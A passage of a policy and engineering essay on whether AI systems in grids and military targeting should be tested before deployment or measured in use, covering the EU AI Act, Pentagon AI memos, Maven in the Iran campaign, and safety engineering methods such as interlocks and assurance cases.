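The grid assistant could be classed as high-risk or not. It supports decisions about load and stability, like the anomaly detector, but it also gives advice that an operator may reject, like the outage warning. The draft also describes a second anomaly detector, whose findings a human operator checks, and classes it as not high-risk. Yet it says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system falls within a listed use. Under the wording of the regulation, there is a good case that the assistant is high-risk, because a wrong recommendation can kill a line worker.

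In places the draft also departs from the argument for measuring first. The Commission concedes that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and cause problems in the electricity supply, but still leaves such forecasts out. If the consequences of failure determine what should be tested, these forecasts should be tested too. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

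If the assistant does count as high-risk, its vendor must meet the requirements before putting it on the market:

- Under Article 9, the vendor has to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, as Openlayer, a company that sells AI evaluation software, explains in a guide to the Act.
- Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people. The vendor must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.
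- Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the vendor must go on collecting and analysing performance data for as long as the system exists.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. The vendor could declare an accuracy of 97% and name its benchmark without showing the grid company how the tool performs in storms. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that many are missing. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. The vendor of a grid tool assesses its own product, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which the Act provides outside assessors.

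None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. For aircraft, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

The EU gave missing standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for the technical standards that vendors would follow. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how companies manage quality. The EU had made measurement a legal requirement before it had agreed how to measure. It postponed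 the requirement as the date approached, and vendors may keep selling in the meantime.

Some of those products will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of the assistant in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same product without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Vendors often replace the AI models in their products, so the exemption may not last long, but that depends on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change. A vendor also has a reason to leave a known weakness alone if fixing it would end the exemption.

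The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore requires no tests of military software that picks targets, although EU law will require tests of some software that protects water mains. The legislators' reason, given in *Recital 24* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is that international law is the more appropriate framework for military uses. International law requires many states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it sets no failure rate. The boundary of the exclusion is also unclear. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

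### Boilers and the historical objection

Societies have often built a technology into their infrastructure before learning to measure it. Commercial steamboats began running in the United States in 1807. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, and in 1852 it required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers. Boilers in factories mostly went without such rules for another half century. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote rules for boilers, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states could adopt.

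This history shows that people will rely on a technology before anyone has measured it. Passengers boarded steamboats for decades without knowing how often the boilers failed. Insurers, notably the Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, eventually made inspection a condition of cover, but by then steamboats had been exploding for half a century.

A practice can last a hundred years and still be wrong, so the history does not by itself disprove the claim about responsibility, but it does suggest a harder objection. Engineers in 1807 could not have written the code of 1915, because later engineers learned much of what it contains by studying boilers that had failed. If governments had insisted on good measurement first, they might have waited decades for steam transport and still not have known what to test. People also die because of the delay when the new technology is safer or more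 useful than the old one.

Those who want measurement first reply that this knowledge came from accidents that killed passengers and factory workers, most of whom had never agreed to the risk. They are right about many of the deaths, because a useful test existed long before most owners had to use it. An inspector fills the boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above the working level. A weak boiler leaks or cracks but does not explode, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam. Congress required this test on steamboats in 1852, so later deaths from untested factory boilers were not needed to gain new knowledge.

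The reply is weaker for failures that nobody could have foreseen. Even when the danger is foreseeable, as it was with the steamboat *Sultana*, a test result is of little use once the operator leaves the conditions it applies to. In April 1865, 13 years after Congress introduced boiler tests, the *Sultana* left Memphis with a hastily patched boiler and about 2,000 people on board, though it was licensed to carry 376. Its boilers exploded and more than a thousand people died.

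AI differs from boilers in ways that mostly strengthen the case for testing first. A boiler explosion was impossible to miss, but an operator who carries out bad advice may never learn that it was bad. Boilers also failed one at a time, whereas ten neighbouring grid companies that use the same assistant share its faults, and a single storm can expose those faults at all ten. On the figures used so far, each company would carry out about ten harmful actions on a storm day, or about a hundred across the region. A boiler design stayed in use long enough for engineers to apply lessons from accidents, while a vendor may replace an AI model before anyone has finished investigating its failures.

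Some AI failures are also much easier to look for than boiler failures were. The grid company can replay a past storm in a simulator as often as it likes, so it cannot use the history of boilers to excuse discovering a weakness during a real storm that such a test would have revealed. But no simulator contains the situations that its builders failed to imagine, and the company cannot wait until it has tested for those. It is reasonable to require the company to run the available tests, in proportion to the harm that a failure could do, and to keep the assistant switched off in conditions for which it has no evidence. The same standard justifies a much longer wait for a weapon that selects its own targets, because a single error may kill many people and nobody can reverse it.

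## The case for deploying quickly and measuring in use

People who want to field AI quickly also want to measure it, but they expect to learn more from a month of use than from a year of tests. They also consider the harm caused by delay.

### What waiting costs

Suppose again that the grid company's operators would take 200 harmful actions a year on their own and 124 with the assistant. If the company tests the assistant for a year before deploying it, its operators will take 76 harmful actions that the assistant would have prevented. These won't appear in any test report, because they look like ordinary control-room mistakes, but a mistake by the assistant would lead to an investigation. Managers who expect blame only for the assistant's mistakes have a reason to test for too long.

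When Pentagon leaders argue for deploying AI quickly, they usually point to the time it saves. Emil Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps wrote an operations order with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. Such an order runs to more than 2,000 pages and used to take six to nine months, but nine writers using the platform finished one in six weeks. They wrote it for an exercise, and Michael does not assess its quality. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that it is still unclear whether the Pentagon's AI-assisted work is any good.

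Delay also matters because opponents keep improving their AI. At a May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin put China about 6 to 12 months behind the United States in AI (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that a single security approval for a Pentagon network can take 12 to 18 months. A US unit that waits that long could go to war with an older model than its opponent has, even though American companies are ahead.

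This argument assumes the new tool is better than what it replaces. If the assistant caused 250 harmful actions a year instead of 124, a year's delay would prevent 50. The harm from delay is therefore a reason to compare the assistant with unaided operators early and to keep the comparison short.

### What use reveals

Project Maven's engineers started with the narrow idea that software could search drone video for analysts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls the idea "correct but insufficient" in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing* (2026). Stanley explains that good image recognition was of little use to analysts turning between eight unconnected screens. A test of the recognition model alone could have produced an excellent score without revealing this problem. The team placed engineers with military units to study how people worked, and built the tools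 around that.

Using a system can also reveal needs that nobody had written down. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon learned from the war with Iran that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture. In the grid control room, operators might find that the assistant's advice tends to arrive while they are on the phone to a repair crew. A simulator would show this problem only if its builders had included phone calls.

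A small pilot can also produce data faster than people can write test questions. In 30 ordinary days the assistant would make 1,200 recommendations on real network situations, compared with the 125 test questions the company had withheld from the vendor. About 20 recommendations would be wrong, and engineers could review each one with the operator who received it. If something went badly, the company could stop the pilot the same morning. However, a short pilot might not include any storms. If the year's ten storm days fell at random, a 30-day pilot would have about a 42% chance of missing all of them, and a summer pilot on a grid where storms come only in winter would miss them all.

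The US Army has adopted a version of this method. At the Senate hearing, Chris Manning, who oversees the Army's research, gave three principles for its new innovation programme: speed is "more important than perfection", soldiers try products early, and the Army confirms demand before investing heavily. The third principle limits the risk of the first two, because a trial stays small until soldiers have shown that they want the product. Michael told the same hearing that the Pentagon had tried LUCAS drones in theatre before making them a permanent programme.

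The Pentagon's critics accept part of the case for deploying quickly and measuring in use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended in December 2025 that the department test weapons in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. But GAO also wanted the department to involve testers from the start, when it plans what to buy.

### Whether a long test outlives the model

A security reviewer examines one fixed version of a system. If the vendor releases a new model every three months, it will have released five by the end of a 15-month review, and the military unit awaiting approval will get permission to use a model it no longer wants. Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, are among the sharper critics of the Pentagon's haste in adopting AI. Yet they want the Pentagon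 to make provisional security approvals the default for models that change often.

Kane and Chaudhry would not relax capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does what the vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. A security review covers only whether the system endangers the network that hosts it. This distinction limits the argument from obsolescence, because a new model makes the old results obsolete but leaves the test usable. The grid company can rerun its 500 benchmark situations in an afternoon. Repeating the storm simulations with real operators takes longer, but the company has already built the simulator and written the storm scenarios. The argument is strongest against reviews in which officials start over with each release.

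### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, turned these arguments into orders in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. He calls military AI a race, concludes that "speed wins", and says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He does not estimate the size of either risk or define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system pursues what people intend.

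His main instructions are these:

- **New models within 30 days.** The Pentagon's digital and AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.
- **Monthly reports on speed.** The same office must measure how fast seven "pace-setting projects" deploy their products and complete each cycle of work. The projects include drone swarms, AI agents for battle management, and GenAI.mil.
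- **A Barrier Removal Board.** The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with certification, security approvals, contracting and hiring rules. Tests that Congress has written into law are beyond the board's power, but it can waive tests that the Pentagon itself requires.
- **Experiments in the field.** Units are to try AI products and give feedback "within days not years", and developers are to update the products faster than an enemy can adapt.

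Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth said that barriers to AI development, including test and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks". This could reverse the burden of proof by requiring an official who wants another month of tests to justify the delay.

The memorandum provides for measurement in use. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on metrics of usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could include accuracy if the AI office defined it that way, but the memorandum sets no acceptable failure rate. The only benchmarks it orders are for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning.

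Usage is far easier to measure than accuracy. Michael reported that 1.4 million people, slightly less than half of the department's three million staff, had entered 65 million prompts into GenAI.mil in its first five months. That is remarkable for a new government platform, but the count would be the same if one answer in ten were wrong and nobody had noticed. If a grid company rewarded its control room for using an AI assistant, the highest usage would come from operators who accepted every recommendation without reading it.

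### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to all national security agencies and gave equal standing to reliability, at least on paper. The text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to staff "without delay". It also tells them to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to have four properties:

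| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | Question for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does it give safe advice in the weather it is approved for? |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | What does it do in a record storm? |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Can engineers make it put crew safety above cost? |
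| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Can the company notice bad advice and stop it? |

The definition of reliability matches the international standard that NIST uses, except that it leaves out "for a given time interval". Without a time interval, a vendor could claim to have met the definition after one afternoon without failures. Controllability matters most for learning in use, because people have to notice a failure before they can correct it.

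In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring speed and safeguards together. He argues that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. His co-author, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

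Trump assigned only part of the verification work. He gave the director of national intelligence and Hegseth, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. He also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. In the public text, he did not name an office to run the tests, set a pass mark or specify what happens to a system that fails. A classified annex may contain more detail. Kane and Chaudhry argue that no Pentagon office could take on the job at the scale needed, and GAO (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced the oversight capacity of the department's main test office.

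Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the 30-day limit to NSPM-11, but Hegseth set that limit, and the president's text gives no number. An agency could therefore take three months over a model and still comply with NSPM-11 if it needed the time for testing, but the Pentagon must also meet Hegseth's 30-day limit.

Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this provision to the dispute with Anthropic. A supplier that believes its model is too unreliable for some military use now has a commercial reason not to press its objection, and this affects what agencies learn from their suppliers.

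### Operational demand in the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran, on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

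Much of the planning went through the Maven Smart System, which has grown from the original image-recognition project into a general planning tool built by Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data, identifies possible targets, and suggests which unit and weapon to use against each. Anthropic's model Claude, which became part of the system in late 2024, can produce and rank target lists. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates.

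Commanders and their staffs clearly wanted Maven. Its classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next, and daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". An army would need many more analysts to find 340 targets a day by hand, which helps explain the demand.

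The number of targets doesn't measure accuracy, because the total would be 13,000 whether 1% of them were mistakes (130 wrong strikes) or 10% were (1,300). Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. The latest public figures they found date from 2024, when the system identified objects correctly 60% of the time in tests by the XVIII Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures can't be turned into a rate of wrong strikes, because people review targets and the software has changed since then. Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to three million users, but the figures he gave, for targets, users and speed, don't show whether it works.

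The campaign's best-known error shows how hard such questions are to settle. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare regards AI's role as unclear. No accuracy test of the model would have found the out-of-date map, and using the system revealed it only after the strike.

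### The objection from trust, and the missed demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds up adoption. If the Pentagon deploys a model within 30 days, they argue, nobody has time to find out how it fails. Operators then run into the failures themselves, stop trusting the model and work around it. Kane and Chaudhry write that a commander fields only what has passed a test that the commander trusts. In their view, a unit that has seen good results will use the tool sooner and for more of its work.

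The Iran figures do not fit this prediction well. Staff used Maven heavily without any published accuracy record, and Stanley spoke of their "insatiable appetite" for it. Perhaps they had seen private test results, or had learned from experience when to believe the system. They may also have trusted it too much. Kane and Chaudhry worry about this as well, because a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates can lead people to defer to it. Unfounded trust seems more dangerous than rejecting a tool, which at least protects operators from its errors. Operators who trust a tool without grounds pass its errors on, and usage figures make that trust look like success.

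The strategy has also produced less public evidence than it promised. Hegseth gave the pace-setting projects six months, until 9 July 2026, to demonstrate their products with their intended users. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, report that the department missed the deadline. Their claim that it had said nothing about the projects' status is too strong, because Stanley had told Congress in May that all seven were under way, and in late June the Pentagon announced the launch of one in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Weeks earlier, according to ExecutiveGov, it had chosen 25 companies for the next round of its drone-swarm project.

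The Agent Network announcement promises rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding" but reports no results, so the launch doesn't show that a demonstration took place. The Pentagon may have held demonstrations in secret. If it did not, one explanation, from Kane and Chaudhry, is that a board can't fix a shortage of engineers, computing power, usable data or evaluators by waiving rules. The missing results are a bigger problem than the missed date, because the case for deploying quickly depends on what people learn in use.

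### When learning in use is defensible

Learning from a system in use is defensible when its failures are visible, limited in harm, reversible and recorded. These conditions rule out less than they might seem to, because a careful organisation can often make sure they are met.

Users can report only the errors they notice, so their feedback will miss some failures however quickly it arrives. A drone crash on a test range is obvious, but a strike on the wrong warehouse may look exactly like a strike on the right one until someone visits the site.

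The limit on harm depends on pace as well as on the size of each error. The expected number of harmful actions from a fault is the number of actions a day, multiplied by the share that the fault makes harmful and by the days until someone fixes it. The grid assistant makes 40 recommendations on an ordinary day, of which 1.7 per 1,000 lead to harm, so a month without correction leads to about two harmful actions. At 340 targets a day, a fault that made one target in a hundred wrong and went unnoticed for ten days would lead to 34 wrong strikes. An organisation that doubles its pace has to find and fix faults in half the time to keep the harm constant.

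Withdrawing a system doesn't necessarily reverse the harm it has caused. The grid company can switch off its assistant, but that won't undo a line worker's death. Switching a system off also becomes harder with time. Defense One reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that every US combatant command uses it. Once the old tools are gone and staff are out of practice with them, a commander who discovers a serious fault in Maven may have no workable alternative.

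| Use | Visible | Limited | Reversible | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine letter | Yes, if someone reads the draft | Yes | Yes, until someone sends it | Rarely, but little depends on it |
| Trying a cheap drone on a range | Yes | Yes | The drone is replaceable | Yes, if testers log each flight |
| Grid assistant, ordinary days, second operator checking | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, except for injuries | Yes, if the company logs outcomes |
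| Grid assistant in a storm | Often not | No, outages can spread | In part | Only if someone checks accepted advice |
| Choosing targets at the pace of the Iran campaign | Often not | No | No | No public record |

The company can move down this table in steps. For one winter, it could run the assistant on live data without showing its advice to the operators, while engineers replay that advice in the simulator. This would supply real storm situations without risk, but it would not show how operators respond. Next, operators could see the advice on ordinary days, with a second person confirming each action. The company would consider using the assistant in storms only after these steps. Some of the 76 harmful actions a year that the assistant could have prevented would still happen in the meantime, but the company would learn about the storm errors before any of them reached the network.

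War sometimes leaves no time for proper testing. A unit under drone attack may be right to use an interceptor without it, because waiting will also kill people. That excuse applies only in emergencies, not to tools that a military has had for years. When the strikes on Iran began, Claude had been part of Maven for more than a year, long enough to compare its target lists with those of human analysts.

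## The case for relying on system safety engineering

Many safety engineers doubt that data on an AI's performance can show whether it is safe enough. People who want to test first and people who want to deploy first both expect it to, though they disagree about timing. The engineers see safety as a property of the whole system, so the grid company could know its assistant's error rate exactly and still not know whether its control room was safe.

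*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes how this can happen in maintenance. An assistant's search tool retrieves a procedure that the company has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, though no single component appears to have failed. The search tool, the model and the technician might all have passed separate tests.

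A system can also remain safe when its AI assistant makes a mistake. If the assistant recommends closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working and an interlock keeps the breaker open, nobody gets hurt. A control room with a mediocre assistant and good interlocks may be safer than one with an excellent assistant and no interlocks. Safety engineers therefore start with the harm and work back to the components. They consider a model's test score late in the process, as one piece of evidence among several.

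### Hazard analysis and failure modes

A hazard analysis of the control room begins with the losses the company wants to avoid, such as a line worker's death or an outage that spreads to neighbouring regions. Engineers then look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. One hazard is a live line with a crew on it.

Engineers can trace a hazard back to its causes in a fault tree. For an AI assistant's advice to kill a line worker, the assistant must recommend closing the breaker, the operator must accept, the interlock must fail, and the earthing that crews attach to a line before touching it must be missing or faulty. The tree also includes branches in which an operator makes the same mistake without AI, and a good interlock blocks those too.

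In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a procedure and ask what would happen if each step came late, in reverse or not at all. Lateness matters a great deal for the assistant. A switching plan that was safe when the assistant calculated it, and that a benchmark with an answer key would mark as correct, may be dangerous ten minutes later because another line has failed.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from a component's possible failures to their effects. Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes for AI systems, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. Five of them might look like this for the grid assistant:

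| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | A new data centre changes power flows | Advice overloads a line | More errors on test cases that engineers rerun every week | Retest, and restrict use until then |
| Overconfidence | The model's confidence doesn't track its accuracy | Operators accept a bad plan | Confident plans fail in the simulator | Hand uncertain cases to the operator |
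| Invention | The model fills a gap in its data | A plan includes a switch that doesn't exist | The switch is not in the equipment list | Software rejects the plan |
| Data failure | Line readings stop updating | The plan fits a network state that has passed | Old timestamps | Block advice based on old readings |
| Unsafe action | Ambiguous instructions | A breaker closes onto a line under repair | The line has an open work permit | An interlock refuses the command |

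The company's benchmark could reveal invention and overconfidence. It could not reveal the data failure, because every benchmark question comes with correct readings.

### Safety integrity levels

Once engineers know the hazards, they have to decide how much protection each one needs. A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses this as the chance that a protective function fails when someone needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the usual scale:

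| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's recommendations is dangerous. That makes about 15 a year, or one in thirty of its 438 annual errors. If the company will tolerate one dangerous action on the network per century, its protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of about 1,460, which is in the SIL 3 range.

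The level applies to the protection rather than to the AI. If someone used the assistant itself as a protective function, its 97% would put it in the lowest band, and its 50% in storms would put it below that band.

These percentages apply to protection that people need at most about once a year. When people need it more often, IEC 61508, the international standard behind the levels, limits dangerous failures per hour instead. A real assessment of this control room would use the hourly limits, but the company would still have to start from a tolerable risk and work out how much protection it needs.

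### Independent protection and the checker's blind spot

The company can add protection with a checker, a program that calculates how each recommended action would change the power flows and rejects any action that would overload a line. Suppose 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker misses 1 dangerous recommendation in 100. If its misses are unrelated to what makes a recommendation dangerous, 1 recommendation in 100,000 would be both dangerous and approved, or about one every seven years.

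But the checker and the assistant may share a weakness. If a faulty sensor reports an open breaker as closed, both of them work from the wrong picture of the network. Suppose the checker is blind to a tenth of the dangerous cases for this reason and misses 1 in 100 of the rest. The share of all recommendations that are dangerous and get through is then

0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,000.

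The company would now see one or two a year. The checker reduces the risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100, which is too little even for SIL 1.

| Checker | Dangerous and approved | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 15 |
| Misses 1 in 100, independently | 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 |
| Blind to a tenth, misses 1 in 100 of the rest | 1 in 9,000 | 1.6 |
| Blind to a tenth, misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 |
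| Blind to a twentieth, misses 1 in 100 of the rest | 1 in 17,000 | 0.9 |

Halving the checker's blind spot nearly halves the danger, while making the checker ten times better at the cases it can detect has almost no effect. The company should therefore spend money on a second source of breaker readings before a better checker.

Blind spots of this kind contributed to the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. That afternoon, the regional coordinator's model of the network gave no usable results for hours, partly because it lacked the correct status of a line that had gone out of service. Without the model, the coordinator's staff could not check how the next failure would affect the network.

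Operators also check the assistant's recommendations, and their mistakes are not independent of the assistant's either. Averaged over the year's recommendations, the operators in the example would miss about 11% of errors, and the assistant is wrong 3% of the time. Multiplying those averages gives an estimate of 49 harmful actions a year. The actual figure is 124, because the assistant makes most of its harmful errors in storms, when operators are least likely to catch them.

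Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, citing experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. This is a problem for the popular method of using one language model to check another. NIST's April 2026 presentation *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes automated probes that split an AI's report into separate claims and use a second language model to compare each one with the source it cites. The probes may catch many invented facts, but where both models have learned the same misconception, the second will tend to approve the first one's mistake.

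An interlock avoids this because it follows a fixed rule. If its records show an open work permit on a line, it blocks any command to close the breaker, whoever sends it. Pan and colleagues recommend such gates for AI agents, placed outside the agent's control. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but give the agent as little authority as untrusted software.

A good interlock also reduces how much the company has to know about the AI assistant, because the company can calculate a pessimistic accident rate without testing the assistant. Suppose the interlock fails 1 time in 10,000. Even if the assistant recommended energising an occupied line every day and the operators always agreed, the breaker would close onto a crew about once in 27 years.

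An interlock only works for dangers that an engineer can write down as a rule, and the rule needs correct data. It won't protect a crew if nobody entered their permit. It also won't help if the AI assistant fails to recommend an action that would have stopped an outage from spreading.

### The assurance case

The company has to combine all this into a decision. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The grid company might make this claim: *on days without a storm warning, with a second operator confirming each action, the assistant is acceptably safe to use in this control room.* To support it, the company would have to show that:

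- its engineers have found the important hazards, using the hazard analysis and records of past incidents;
- fewer than one dangerous action per century will reach the network, using the assistant's error rate in simulated shifts, the checker's miss rate and tests for shared blind spots;
- operators can work without the assistant if it fails, using the results of regular drills;
- someone will notice if any of this stops being true, using the monitoring plan.

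The benchmark score of 97% supports a small part of the second point. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as a forecast that misses a storm. Pan and colleagues add that the case should state what would make it out of date, since the evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

A weak safety case can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, and its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A grid company that has already bought its assistant could make the same mistake.

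### Guidance for energy and other industrial systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as switchgear, pumps and valves. The main guidance on AI in such systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

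The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because a model may produce plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Models that predict generator failures fit well within these limits. It is less clear whether the grid assistant does, because although its operators formally make every decision, an operator who approves a plan in ten seconds during a storm has in effect left the decision to a language model.

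The agencies ask infrastructure operators to gather evidence by testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only then in production. Operators should know the states in which the AI fails and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control.

CISA and its partners want false alarms compared with the number of real problems. This matters for the checker because even if it wrongly rejected only 1% of safe recommendations, it would reject 146 safe ones a year and about 14 dangerous ones. With about ten false alarms for every correct one, operators might start to override the checker.

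The guidance is weaker on numbers. Its worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has targets for downtime and cost but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. Failures that the AI doesn't predict are surely a more serious risk, and the example sets no limit on them.

NIST is planning its own guide for the same operators. Sheh and Stanley outlined it in April 2026 as a critical infrastructure profile, which adapts NIST's voluntary AI framework to one field. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the profile will set out risk-management practices for operators to consider in sectors including energy, water and transport, so it will not forbid any use of AI.

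### Aviation

Aviation regulators set safety requirements for the aircraft first, then derive the software requirements from them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how the software standard, DO-178, takes its requirements from ARP 4754, the standard for whole aircraft systems. The paper treats this as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable, quantitative thresholds of a kind that AI regulation lacks.

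Aircraft certification sets limits on failure rates, but DO-178 does not assign a failure rate to software. Instead, developers have to trace their code to written requirements and test it against them. They cannot trace a neural network this way, because its millions of parameters do not individually correspond to requirements.

EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, is trying to fill this gap. It published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In a paper for a September 2026 conference it sorts AI by its role:

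| Level | Role of the AI | Grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Assists a person | The assistant |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An assistant that switches lines while an operator watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An unattended control room |

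The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal covers models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, so an assistant built on a language model would have no route to approval yet. EASA said in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would forbid safety-related systems to keep learning during operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, but it is not yet a rule.

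Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would prefer that AI never have authority over safety-critical decisions.

For evidence, EASA asks whether tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, whether the training data represent the declared operating envelope, and how the results connect to the safety assessment. It also asks whether the human's expected role is realistic, because placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Tools may be exempt from formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The blind-spot calculation shows how much this exemption depends on the verification being independent.

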